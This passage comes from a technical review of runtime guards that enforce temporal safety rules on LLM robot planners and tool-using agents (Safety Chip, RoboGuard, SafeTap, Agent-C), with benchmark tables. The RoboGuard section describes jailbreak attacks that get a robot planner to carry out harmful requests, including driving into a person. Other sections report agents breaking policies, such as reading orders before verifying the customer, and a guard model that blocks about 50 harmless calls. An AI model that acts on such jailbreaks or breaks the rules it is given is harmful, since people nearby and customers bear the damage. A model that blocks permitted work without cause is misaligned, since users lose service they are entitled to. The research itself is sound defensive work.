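In the same run, a poor explanation led to another rejection. After shelving the book, GPT-4 tried to stop. The program permits stopping only in an accepting state, so it rejected this too. The explanation covered the television and the mail but not the statue, although the robot had already passed through the hallway on its way to the bedside table. GPT-4 dealt with the mail and the television and tried to stop again, and the program rejected that as well.

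The whole run included 17 actions and four rejections. It required 26 calls to GPT-4, one for each proposal and one for each explanation. The robot also made an unnecessary trip from the bedside table to the coffee machine and back, because the program raises a rule only when the model is about to break it.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot

Yang and colleagues first tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, such as putting salmon in the fridge. They gave the planner a worked example with the correct actions for each task, to keep the tasks themselves easy. They then added one to five rules, all compatible with the task. The rules in the "four rooms" test covered only the order and number of room visits, while those in the "household objects" test also covered actions such as closing a fridge after opening it.

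The comparison included GPT-4 without the rules and GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt. Success means the plan was executable and reached the goal, even if it broke a rule.

| Planner | Four rooms: success (%) | Four rooms: safe (%) | Household objects: success (%) | Household objects: safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
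| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100 | 54 | 96 | 62 |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The safety rate in the last row is perfect by design, because the same automaton defined violations and blocked them, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. The 98% success rate is more informative, because it means GPT-4 nearly always found a permitted way to finish once it had the error messages. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 runs per cell, so differences of a few points mean little.

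Putting the rules in the prompt left more than a third of the runs unsafe, and clearer wording hardly helped, so ambiguous English was not the main problem. Mistranslation, however, made Safety Chip's results substantially worse. With unchecked formulas, the program enforced some wrong rules, which allowed violations and blocked actions that the task needed.

For the robot tests, Yang and colleagues used two tasks and up to ten rules, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. Safety Chip completed the task in 98% of runs and broke no rules. GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt also completed the task in 98% of runs, but obeyed all the rules in only 34%. Code as Policies, in which the model writes a whole Python program for the robot, completed the task in 53% of runs and obeyed all the rules in 55%.

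The two planners without Safety Chip were safe much less often when there were more rules. With fewer than five rules, GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt was safe in 75% of runs and Code as Policies in 70%. With more than five, the rates fell to 0% and 40%.

These tests used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models probably follow written rules better, but they still break some. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) gave five recent Qwen models a customer service policy in the prompt, and a judge model found a breach in 9.7% of the conversations.

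Safety Chip's own tasks were also short and came with solutions to similar problems. On SELP's longer tasks, where a plan counted as safe only if it also completed the task, Safety Chip's safety rate was well below 100%.

### Does the explanation help?

Safety Chip needs only the text of each action, which every commercial model provides. If the planner can't use feedback, the program can still stop the robot before a violation. Yang and colleagues' main argument for re-prompting is that it changes what the model is likely to do next. If a program only removes an action, the model's probabilities don't change, and its next choice is likely to resemble the one that failed. In the robot tests, GPT-4 used greedy decoding, so without new input it would have tended to repeat the rejected action.

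*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a forerunner of Safety Chip from the same laboratory, tested how much it helps to tell the model why an action failed. It looked at impossible actions, such as grabbing something with no free hand, in 100 types of household task across seven simulated homes. The program needed 7.67 corrections per task when it worked down the model's list of candidate actions without giving feedback, 1.08 when it re-prompted with only "Task Failed", and 0.72 when it re-prompted with the cause of the error. The cause therefore accounted for only a small part of the improvement. It mattered more on a real robot, where the share of plans that could be executed in full rose from 75% with the bare message to 100% with the cause, although this test had only 12 cases.

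*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compared three kinds of feedback on planning problems and graph colouring: a bare rejection, a report of the first error, and a report of every error. The level of detail often made little difference. Much of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker, and repeating the same prompt until the checker accepted an answer produced much of the same gain.

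The type of information given to the model may explain the disagreement. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, varied the error message in 50 small text adventure games, with at most four calls per game. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% of the games when told only that a certain command was not permitted. Details of where the plan had failed and which command had caused the failure raised this to 36%, and adding a list of up to 12 commands permitted at that point raised it to 72%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 16%, 18% and 58%.

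Safety Chip's messages name the broken rule but do not list the permitted actions. The program could produce such a list by testing every available action against the automaton. This would give the model the same information as a mask, but as advice it could ignore. *Soteria* (2026), a system for agents that call software tools, does something similar. When it blocks a call, the error message lists the actions available in the current state.

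Explanations help in tool use too, though by less. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, naming the broken rule and adding a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange, raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48. Average task success was 72.7% without enforcement, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explanations. The largest of the five models did worse with explanations than with bare denials, but each task ran only once per condition, so this may be due to chance.

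### Repeated calls and longer prompts

Each rejection in Safety Chip requires two more model calls, one for the explanation and one for the new proposal. The explanation prompts are long. After only three accepted actions, the one for "grab book" lists 144 truth values (12 propositions at 12 moments). The error messages also stay in the planner's input for the rest of the run. Since every call includes the text so far, the total text the model processes grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, unless the provider stores and reuses earlier computation. This overhead matters enough that *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which introduces Agent-C, uses tokens generated per task as one of its main measures.

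Leaving out the explanation avoids a call but can lead to more rejections later. *MetaPermit* (2026), an access control system for AI agents, tested this on 70 attack cases. The agent ran into at least one more denial in 70% of cases after a generic denial, and in 77% when the program blocked calls silently.

### When the attempts run out

Retrying does not guarantee a permitted action, however many attempts are allowed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in the workshop version, where the system failed only when faulty reasoning or a faulty explanation kept GPT-4 from ever producing a safe action. They do not state a retry limit.

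Suppose each proposal is permitted with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is then $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.5$ and five attempts, this is about 3% for one step, but over a plan with twenty such steps, the chance of getting stuck at least once is 47%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a model that has misinterpreted the situation may repeat the same mistake. On 15 of their games, Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four calls to eight. With bare error messages, neither model solved more games. With the list of permitted commands, Qwen went from 11 games solved to 12, and Llama from 9 to 11. A higher limit therefore helps little unless each rejection gives the model new information.

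Even good feedback can't help a model solve a problem that is too hard for it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested four current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and let them revise a rejected plan twice. On easy and medium tasks, three of the four ended with a loss (lower is better) of at most 0.13, but on the hardest tasks all four remained between 0.77 and 0.82.

The right response to reaching the limit depends on the setting. *VeriPlan* (2025), a planning assistant for everyday users, allows three attempts and then asks the user to adjust the rules or how strictly they apply. That makes sense for personal preferences but would be a poor way to handle a hospital's contamination rule. *RegenHarness* (2026) responds to an unsafe robot action by stopping the robot safely and then handing control to a person. It can also forbid the robot to repeat a failed action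 without new evidence.

Stopping is not always safe, though. A chemical plant, for example, keeps running while its controller waits for an acceptable command. In *OperAItor* (2026), some configurations send no new command after the failed attempts, while another simulates the plant to find an action that is better than doing nothing.

A planner that reaches its retry limit may still have dozens of permitted actions that the model failed to propose, and a larger model or a search program might find one. If a complete mask is empty, however, every available action is forbidden and retrying is useless. The planner then has to go back to an earlier step, if the robot can still undo what it has done, or someone has to change the task or the rules.

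Safety Chip can't easily tell these situations apart, because its automaton covers the rules but not the task. In the hospital delivery, it would accept a first trip to the store room and then reject every attempt to enter the ward. No explanation could help then, because the robot would already have made the mistake. Adding the delivery to the rules would prevent this.

Yang and colleagues also ran three tests in which the rules contradicted the task. Both of the other planners broke the rules, whereas Safety Chip aborted without entering an unsafe state. The researchers do not explain why it aborted. The automaton could not have detected the conflict without access to the task, so GPT-4 probably gave up after receiving the error messages. The program permits this as long as no rule still requires an action.

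## RoboGuard and SafeTap: correcting what the model has proposed

A program can correct the model's proposal by choosing a replacement itself, without asking the model to try again. RoboGuard does this for whole plans, and SafeTap does it for the individual movements of a four-legged robot, fifty times a second. Like Safety Chip, both need only the text of the model's proposal.

### Deriving formulas from a map

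*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which is designed for robots whose users may be hostile. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, or jailbreak. A rule such as "do not harm anyone" is also too general for an automaton, because what it forbids depends on who and what is near the robot.

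RoboGuard therefore has a second language model write the formulas, one that never sees the user's messages. Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o for this model, which they call the root of trust. Before the robot starts, a designer gives the model the general rules and a list of the robot's commands, such as "goto" and "inspect". While the robot works, the model also receives the current map, a graph of regions and objects with links showing where the robot can drive and which objects it can reach. The model takes one rule at a time, reasons in writing about what the rule implies on this map, and produces LTL constraints with a justification for each. The program joins the constraints with "and" into a single formula, $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$.

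For the hospital robot, a designer might write only "do not spread contamination". If the map marked the store room as contaminated, the model could produce

$$G(\text{goto(store)} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{goto(ward)})$$

The constraints change with the map. In one run on a real robot, the user asked the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so the model wrote no constraints and the robot explored. Once the mapping software added a person, the model wrote a constraint against driving there, and the program blocked the approach.

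The propositions in these formulas stand for commands, so they don't cover the rooms the robot crosses on the way to its destination. The "inspect" command also drives the robot to the object, so the model has to ban inspecting anything in the ward as well.

### What "as little as possible" means

In its second stage, RoboGuard reconciles the proposed plan with $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as a safe plan that follows the user's preferences as far as possible. They take the precise meaning of this from Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, who studied robots that can't satisfy all their instructions at once. For example, a car may have to leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle. Each formula $\varphi_i$ carries a reward, and the value of a trace $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards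 for the formulas it satisfies:

$$\text{Rew}(\tau) = \sum_{i\,:\,\tau \models \varphi_i} \text{rew}(\varphi_i)$$

The least violating trace is the one with the highest total reward. To rank $n$ formulas strictly, a designer can set the reward of the $i$-th to $2^{n-i}$. With three formulas, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1, so the first outweighs the other two together.

RoboGuard has only two formulas, so $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ would have a reward of 2 and the proposed plan a reward of 1. Following a safe plan gives a total reward of 3. If the plan is unsafe, the highest possible total is 2, which every safe behaviour achieves. Because the whole plan counts as one formula, a robot that follows 19 of 20 steps and skips the forbidden one gets the same total as a robot that stands still.

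RoboGuard's implementation compiles $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ into an automaton, runs the proposed plan through it and checks whether the last state is accepting. If so, it returns the plan unchanged. Otherwise it returns $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ alone, which any safe behaviour satisfies. It does not remove the offending step or search for a similar plan that is safe, so in practice RoboGuard accepts or rejects whole plans.

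Checking the last state matters for some rules. For example, to stop the robot from blocking an emergency exit, the model can generate a rule that the robot must later do something else after driving to the exit. A plan that ends at the exit never reaches a dead state, but RoboGuard rejects it because it ends in a non-accepting state.

The original method, by Tůmová and colleagues, combines the automaton with a model of the robot's surroundings and searches for the path with the highest total. It needs only one search, whereas trying every subset of $n$ formulas could take $2^n$. It could also give partial credit if a designer split the user's request into several formulas. Suppose the hospital robot's planner proposes visiting the store room, the pharmacy and then the ward. RoboGuard would reject the whole plan. With a separate goal for each room, the search could find the order ward, pharmacy,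 store room, which reaches all three and obeys the rule. But if the robot was supposed to carry something from the store room to the ward, the new plan would be useless.

### Tests with harmful requests

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a planner that also used GPT-4o. They wrote ten versions of each of seven kinds of harmful request and tried all 70 in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per attack. The rules required the robot to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas. In the last two attacks, the attacking program could adapt its prompts to RoboGuard.

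| Attack | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard (%) | With RoboGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Fixed jailbreak text around the request | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| Automated jailbreak prepared in advance | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| Automated jailbreak that sees RoboGuard's verdicts | Not applicable | 2.5 |
| Automated jailbreak that also sees the map and constraints | Not applicable | 5.2 |

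On a real wheeled robot, the automated jailbreak succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, although this test covered only 35 harmful requests.

The planner completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. These included finding a seat and checking whether a door was closed, which hardly conflict with the rules. The harmful requests contained nothing worth preserving. No test combined a legitimate job with one forbidden step, so the results don't show how much of a user's plan remains after a correction.

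Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always returns something that satisfies $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes. The remaining failures therefore came from missing or wrong constraints, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In the office building, the automated jailbreak succeeded in 4.3% of trials when the model wrote out its reasoning and 12.8% when it did not. When the researchers made the model's output more random, the rate without reasoning rose to 25.7%, while the rate with reasoning did not change.

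Each check takes one call to the model and about 4,330 tokens. Unlike in Safety Chip, a rejection requires no further calls. However, RoboGuard has to repeat the check as the robot updates its map and plan. Ravichandran and colleagues do not report how many seconds a check takes. They note that RoboGuard depends on an accurate map and that LTL may be unsuitable where safety depends on the physics of the robot's movement.

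### One correction in SafeTap

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) deals with movement more directly. It controls a simulated four-legged robot with ordinary English commands from a person or a planning model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into a 17-bit string that encodes the gait, a speed level from 0 to 15, the turning direction, which feet touch the ground, and whether the robot crouches or jumps. Another 20 bits describe the environment, including terrain, slope, nearby obstacles and battery level.

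A shield checks every translated action and overrides the unsafe ones. It is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output at each transition. If the shield is in state $q_t$, the environment reading is $e_t$ and the proposed action is $a_t$, then the executed action and the next state are

$$a'_t = \lambda(q_t, a_t, e_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t, a'_t, e_t)$$

When the proposal is safe, $a'_t$ is the same as $a_t$. One of the rules limits the speed on slippery ground:

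$$G(\text{terrain} = \text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \le 3)$$

Suppose the ground is slippery and the translated command has a speed of 5. The shield looks up its current state, the terrain and the proposed speed, and finds that the action would break the rule. It outputs an action with a speed of at most 3, and the robot carries that out. The shield then updates its state according to the corrected action. If the next command has a speed of 2, it passes unchanged.

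This rule needs no memory, but others do. For example, a rule that stops the robot after it has slipped for several steps requires the shield to track how long the slipping has lasted.

The speed rule permits four replacements, from 0 to 3. Rodríguez and Sánchez want to preserve the intention behind the command where possible, but they do not define which permitted action is closest to it. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the underlying method, shows how to define closeness for numbers. The program chooses the permitted value $y'$ that minimises the distance $|y - y'|$ from the proposed value $y$. Here it would choose 3. The part that computes the replacement therefore needs the original proposal as well as the environment reading.

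In another of their examples, the allowed output also depends on the previous input. The environment supplies a number $x$ and the controller answers with $y$. If $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must be above 9. If $x$ is at least 10, the current $y$ must be at most $x$. After an $x$ of 5, the environment supplies 10 and the controller proposes 11. The earlier 5 requires a $y$ above 9 and the current 10 requires a $y$ of at most 10, so the shield changes 11 to 10, the only whole number that satisfies both rules.

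### Rules that hold whatever the environment does

The speed rule is easy to enforce if the robot can slow down immediately. Suppose instead that it can drop by at most two speed levels per step. At level 6 on dry ground, it has broken no rule. But if the ground is slippery at the next step, the lowest level it can reach is 4, which is too fast. Level 6 is not a dead state, because the robot will satisfy the rule if the ground stays dry, but the robot can't control whether it does.

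To rule out such states, SafeTap's synthesis program treats the task as a game. In each round, the environment picks a reading and the system answers with an action. The system wins if it obeys the rules forever, whatever the environment does. For a safety rule, one can find the winning states by starting with the set $W_0$ of states in which no rule has been broken. One then repeatedly removes every state in which some reading leaves no action that stays inside the set:

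$$W_{k+1} = \{\, q \in W_k : \forall e\; \exists a\;\; \delta(q,a,e) \in W_k \,\}$$

When no more states can be removed, those left form the winning region. The search for dead states is more lenient, because it keeps a state if even one sequence of readings and actions leads to success. In the braking example, the winning region contains levels 0 to 5, so the shield would limit the speed to 5 even on dry ground.

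SELP's mask doesn't provide this guarantee, because its automaton tracks only the robot's own actions. A mask built from the winning region would provide it, and the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues designed to list safe actions in advance work this way. RoboGuard doesn't provide it either, because it writes new constraints after the map changes and so can't prepare for a person who steps in front of the moving robot.

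Some rules can't be guaranteed this way. A robot can't ensure that no one ever enters its room, for instance, because a person can always walk in. The winning region is then empty, and the designer has to weaken the rule or assume something about the environment. Rodríguez and Sánchez give the example of assuming that a slope changes by at most two levels per step. Such assumptions make a shield less restrictive, but the guarantee no longer applies if the real ground is steeper than the model allows. Tumova and colleagues also stress in their tutorial that the guarantees of formal synthesis depend on how closely the model matches reality and on how large a problem a computer can solve.

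The same difficulty explains why Rodríguez and Sánchez built a shield instead of synthesising the robot's whole controller. They expected a complete controller to be too cautious, to rely on too simple a model or to be too large to compute. The shield only has to model the part of the world that the safety rules mention, and the language model handles the rest.

### Overhead and interventions

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four simulated robot designs in 120 runs each, with 1,000 steps per run. Without the shield, the robots broke a rule 495 times under a human operator and 560 times under the planning model. With the shield, they never broke a rule, which follows from the shield's design, as with Safety Chip.

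The shield took an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step, about half a percent of the 20 milliseconds available. It is fast because the synthesis program does most of the computation before the robot starts, leaving only a table lookup and a few bitwise operations for each step. The reported translation time of 3.58 milliseconds per step is too short for a new call to a large commercial model, so it is probably an average over many steps that reuse a translation.

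The number of interventions is harder to interpret. In one test, the robots received strange or vague commands, such as a request to show how nervous they were. The shield's average intervention rate was 7.05%. If this is a share of all steps, it amounts to about 11,300 interventions in 160 runs, whereas the same robots without a shield committed 123 violations. The difference may arise because a violation that lasted many steps counted only once, or because the shield changed many safe actions.

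Rodríguez and colleagues explain how such needless changes can arise. A shield built from one winning strategy compares each proposed action with the one that strategy would take, and can override a safe action because it differs. A shield built from the whole winning region interferes less but takes longer to compute. SafeTap's shield comes from a single synthesised controller, so it may also override safe actions.

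The robots' average speed also fell in this test, from 10.95 to 7.08. If these are speed levels from 0 to 15, changing 7.05% of the actions could directly lower the average by at most about 1.06 levels. Most of the slowdown must then have another cause, perhaps that the robots took time to speed up again after a correction.

In longer runs under the planning model, the shield made 5.2 corrections per 10,000 steps. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the intervention rate for strange commands as only slightly higher than normal, so the two rates probably measure different things.

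These longer runs also tested whether the planning model could learn from corrections. After each correction, another instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained to the planner what had changed and why. These explanations reduced the average number of repeated unsafe proposals from 42 to 17 per robot design. They serve the same purpose as in Safety Chip, but the robot can act without waiting for a better proposal.

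### Replacing an action without knowing its purpose

A full mask removes a forbidden action before the model can select it, so the output doesn't show that the model would have produced it. Correction keeps the original proposal visible, so developers can record it, compare it with what the robot did and notice when a planner repeatedly proposes something dangerous. The model that writes SafeTap's explanations also needs both the original and the corrected action.

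The disadvantage is that the correction program has no information about why the model proposed the original action. With masking, the model still chooses among the permitted actions and can take the user's request into account. A correction program has only the rules and, at best, a measure of distance from the original action. The simplest filters, such as one that SafeDec compares with masking, substitute the same default action every time.

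Rodríguez and colleagues give an example in which a robot must not turn left twice in a row, and the shield replaces the second left turn with a right turn. This obeys the rule, but if the robot was making two quarter turns to face the other way, it ends up facing its original direction.

Distance is a reasonable guide for speeds, since a robot told to move at level 5 will usually still reach its destination at level 3. For rooms or tools, an engineer has to decide what "close" means. A delivery to the room next to a forbidden ward, for example, does not help the patient in the ward. Neither study measured how often a robot still completed the user's task after a correction.

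## Agent-C: the same rules enforced in both ways on tool calls

Agent-C enforces ordering rules on software agents, which are language models that call tools such as a shop's order database. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues built it at the University of Illinois and describe it in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. In one of its two modes, the program has access to the model's token probabilities and can undo part of a forbidden call. In the other, it receives only finished text and has to prompt the model again from the start. Kamath and colleagues ran both modes on one model with the same rules and tasks, which Wu and colleagues did not do when they compared SELP with Safety Chip.

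### Rules that depend on data

In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a camera and gave an order number. The agent should have confirmed her identity first, but it immediately looked up the order and told her what was in it, even though it was supervised by DynaGuard, a language model trained as a guard to judge whether an agent follows a written policy.

Requiring some identification before the lookup would not be enough, because a customer could identify herself correctly and then ask about someone else's order. The rule has to connect the output of one call with an argument of a later one. Slightly simplified, Agent-C's version is

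$$\forall t\,\big(\text{tool}_t = \text{get order} \rightarrow \exists t' < t\,(\text{tool}_{t'} = \text{find user} \,\wedge\, \text{output}_{t'} = \text{owner}(\text{order}_t))\big)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the trace. For every call that reads an order, an earlier call must have identified the user who owns that order.

The trace may not show who owns an order, so the tool developers also supply read-only lookup functions, such as $\text{owner}$. Another compares the payment method for a refund with the one the customer originally used. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, although its instructions forbade this.

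A finite automaton can't handle such rules in general, because it has a fixed number of states. Take the simpler rule that an agent must open a file before reading it. With three files, the automaton needs $2^3 = 8$ live states to record which ones the agent has opened. With twenty files, it needs more than a million. If a file name can be any string, no finite number of states is enough.

One way around this is to track each customer, file or order separately. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for written company procedures, such as the rules for booking business trips. It tracks the rules for each route with a separate small set of states, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. It uses a logic solver only for the arguments of a call, such as the travel class.

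Agent-C uses Z3 throughout. Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, where the formula can involve numbers, strings and other data. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into formulas of first-order logic, which can contain "for every" and "there is", and passes them to Z3.

### One tool call, step by step

When the program can read the model's probabilities, Agent-C produces a tool call as follows:

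1. The model writes the name of a tool. A grammar for tool calls masks tokens that would break the format.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If one has the wrong type, such as a word in place of a number, the program deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
3. When the call is complete, the program runs the lookups that the rules mention, adds the call to the trace and asks the solver whether the trace can still satisfy the rules.
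4. If it can, the program executes the call and records the output.
5. If it can't, the program deletes the text back to the tool name, and the model starts the call again.
6. After a set number of failures, the program adds an error message with possible reasons to the model's input and moves on.

The mask in the first two steps enforces only the format. Like SELP, Agent-C tests the safety rules on finished proposals, so the solver receives only complete calls.

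Kamath and colleagues describe a run in which a customer wants to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, proposed reading the order before identifying the customer, and the program rejected the call. The model identified the customer only in the next round of the conversation, after more reasoning, and then completed the exchange.

If the model writes plain text instead of a call, the program uses the solver to check whether the trace could end at this point. If a rule still requires another call, the run ends with an error status. The proof that Agent-C obeys its rules covers only runs that end without this status. Agent-C can therefore stop an agent from reading a file too early, but it can't make the agent close the file afterwards. Safety Chip instead rejects the attempt to stop.

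### The solver and the dead state

The solver's question is another form of the dead-state test. If $\tau$ is the trace including the proposed call and $\Psi$ is the conjunction of all the rules, the program keeps the call only if

$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge \Psi$$

is satisfiable, where $[\![\tau]\!]$ is the formula that fixes the events so far. If no finite trace begins with these events and obeys every rule, the formula is unsatisfiable, which corresponds to a dead state.

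Because all the rules are in one formula, the solver also detects conflicts between them, as a combined automaton does. Suppose one rule requires an agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids it to close the system log. Opening the log breaks neither rule, but the agent could not then satisfy both, so Agent-C blocks that call.

Like the automaton for the hospital delivery, the formula can miss dead ends caused by the environment. A rule may require a later call that the shop's database will reject, and the formula doesn't describe how the database will respond. Anand and colleagues partly account for this by treating the procedure as a game in which the environment chooses the results of the calls, as SafeTap's synthesis program does.

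The solver is also slower and less predictable than an automaton's table lookup. Z3 can reuse work from earlier calls, but each new question still requires a search. Kamath and colleagues set a two-minute limit. A call goes through only if the solver returns a positive answer, so a timeout can block a permitted call but can't admit a forbidden one.

### The two modes on one model

Kamath and colleagues compared the modes on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent was Qwen3-8B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule, and the token counts are averages per request to the agent.

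| | Shop, constrained | Shop, re-prompting | Airline, constrained | Airline, re-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that obey the rules (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Utility (%) | 42.11 | 36.52 | 39.27 | 36.73 |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Input tokens from re-prompting | 0 | 1,439 | 0 | 2,518 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected output tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

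Compared with re-prompting, constrained generation used 24% fewer input tokens and 40% fewer output tokens in the shop, and 40% and 54% fewer at the airline. Almost all of the difference in output is rejected text. Re-prompting discarded 43% of the model's output in the shop and 55% at the airline, compared with about 5% for constrained generation. Excluding rejected text, the two modes wrote 341 and 343 tokens per request in the shop, and 392 and 401 at the airline.

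The difference in utility is much less certain. The shop figures are consistent with 48 of 114 tasks and 42 of 115, a gap of six tasks, and the airline gap is little more than one task. If the runs were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 6 points for the shop and 10 for the airline, which is larger than the differences. Both modes had the same tasks, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. The researchers repeated each experiment three times, but this captures only the randomness of the simulated customer, not the choice of tasks.

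Enforcing the rules in either mode raised utility far more than switching between modes did. Without a guard, Qwen3-8B had a utility of 11.3% on the shop tasks and 12.0% on the airline tasks. Re-prompting raised each figure by about 25 points, and constrained generation scored 5.6 and 2.5 points higher than re-prompting.

### What differs besides masking

Both modes run the same solver check on a finished call, so the safety rule does not explain the gap. The format mask may explain some of it. Re-prompting does not prevent the model from writing malformed calls, so the rejected tokens come from those as well as from calls that break a rule. The constrained mode can also repair one wrong argument without discarding the rest of the call.

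After going back, Agent-C lowers the scores of the tokens it has already tried. *IterGen* (2024), which Kamath and colleagues cite for going back, multiplies each such score by $(1-\gamma)^{\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ is a "recurrence penalty" between 0 and 1. This makes a repeat less likely but does not rule it out, whereas SELP sets the probability of a rejected action to zero.

The re-prompting mode has no such penalty. As written, the algorithm sends the model the same input again and adds an error message only after every attempt has failed. The Qwen models also used greedy decoding, so several attempts may have produced the same forbidden call, which would explain much of the rejected output.

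This makes the mode a weak version of re-prompting. Safety Chip explains each rejection before the next attempt, and Ray and Goyal found that detailed feedback can help a lot. The experiment shows that going back with a penalty wastes less text than repeating the same request, but not that masking is better than useful feedback.

More experimental conditions would separate these effects. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) shows how to do this for a simpler task, in which a model chooses a tool or declines to use one. A free answer and a single constrained token differ both in which tokens the model can write and in how long the answer can be, so the study adds a third condition, a free answer that stops after the first line. For Agent-C, the useful additions would be re-prompting with a format mask and re-prompting with an explanation after every rejection.

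### Adding a mask to good advice

Anand and colleagues came closer to the second of these. Their program can give advice in text only, or give the same advice and also change the token probabilities. For example, when an agent tries to book a train before making a required call, the program quotes the rule and supplies the exact call to make first, with its arguments filled in.

In the second mode, the program masks the names of forbidden tools and known forbidden argument values before the model chooses. It also adds a bonus to tokens that continue a useful call, and the bonus grows at each step until the agent makes that call. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed correctly in all five runs, first with advice only and then with the mask and bonus added.

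| Agent | IT operations | Patient care | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 38 | 9 / 42 | 18 / 30 | 36 / 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 / 55 | 77 / 37 | 26 / 40 | 57 / 61 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 77 / 57 | 79 / 65 | 25 / 25 | 66 / 50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70 / 66 | 65 / 58 | 39 / 18 | 64 / 55 |

The mask and bonus helped Llama in every domain, raising its average from 21% to 42%. They gave mixed results for Qwen3-8B, the model from the Agent-C experiment, and never helped the other two models. Each figure has a standard error of up to 8 points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the drop from 77% to 37% is too large for chance to explain.

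One patient care task shows why Llama benefits. The agent has to treat a patient who is low on magnesium, and it must check the inventory before giving any food. Llama first tried to give the patient milk. The program blocked the call and returned a message to check the inventory, but Llama made other calls instead, repeated the blocked one and never treated the patient. With the mask, Llama could not choose the food call before checking the inventory, and the bonus made that check more likely. It then found cheese in the inventory and gave it to the patient.

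A stronger model can follow the advice without this help, and the changed probabilities may then do harm. If the model gives a token a probability of 5% and no other token has a bonus, the first bonus raises it to 37% and the third to 62%. The model may therefore make a call before it has worked out the right arguments. The agents also proposed more calls in this mode in 15 of the 16 combinations. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-8B went from 4.2 to 14.2 calls per task.

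Neither study isolates the effect of masking, since Anand and colleagues always combined it with the bonus. But their results suggest that the ranking in the Agent-C experiment depends on how little information the model gets in the re-prompting mode.

### Comparisons with other guards

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C's constrained mode with DynaGuard and AgentSpec. AgentSpec checks each call against rules that a developer writes in a small programming language. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest open model they tested.

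| Guard | Shop: obeys rules (%) | Shop: utility (%) | Airline: obeys rules (%) | Airline: utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100.0 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 35.8 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |

A guard can raise utility because a task counts only if the agent followed the rules. Without a guard, Qwen3-32B followed them in 37.7% of the shop tasks, so its utility could not have exceeded 37.7%.

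DynaGuard lowered utility in the shop, apparently because it rejected too many calls. Anand and colleagues found the same problem in their own tests. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked about 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it required user confirmation at a point where the policy did not.

AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C in one case, the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. The 2.8-point difference amounts to between one and two tasks, so it may be chance. With the two smaller Qwen models, Agent-C had higher utility on these tasks too, by 1.2 and 12.6 points. Agent-C's airline results also don't improve with model size, since Qwen3-8B did slightly better than Qwen3-32B.

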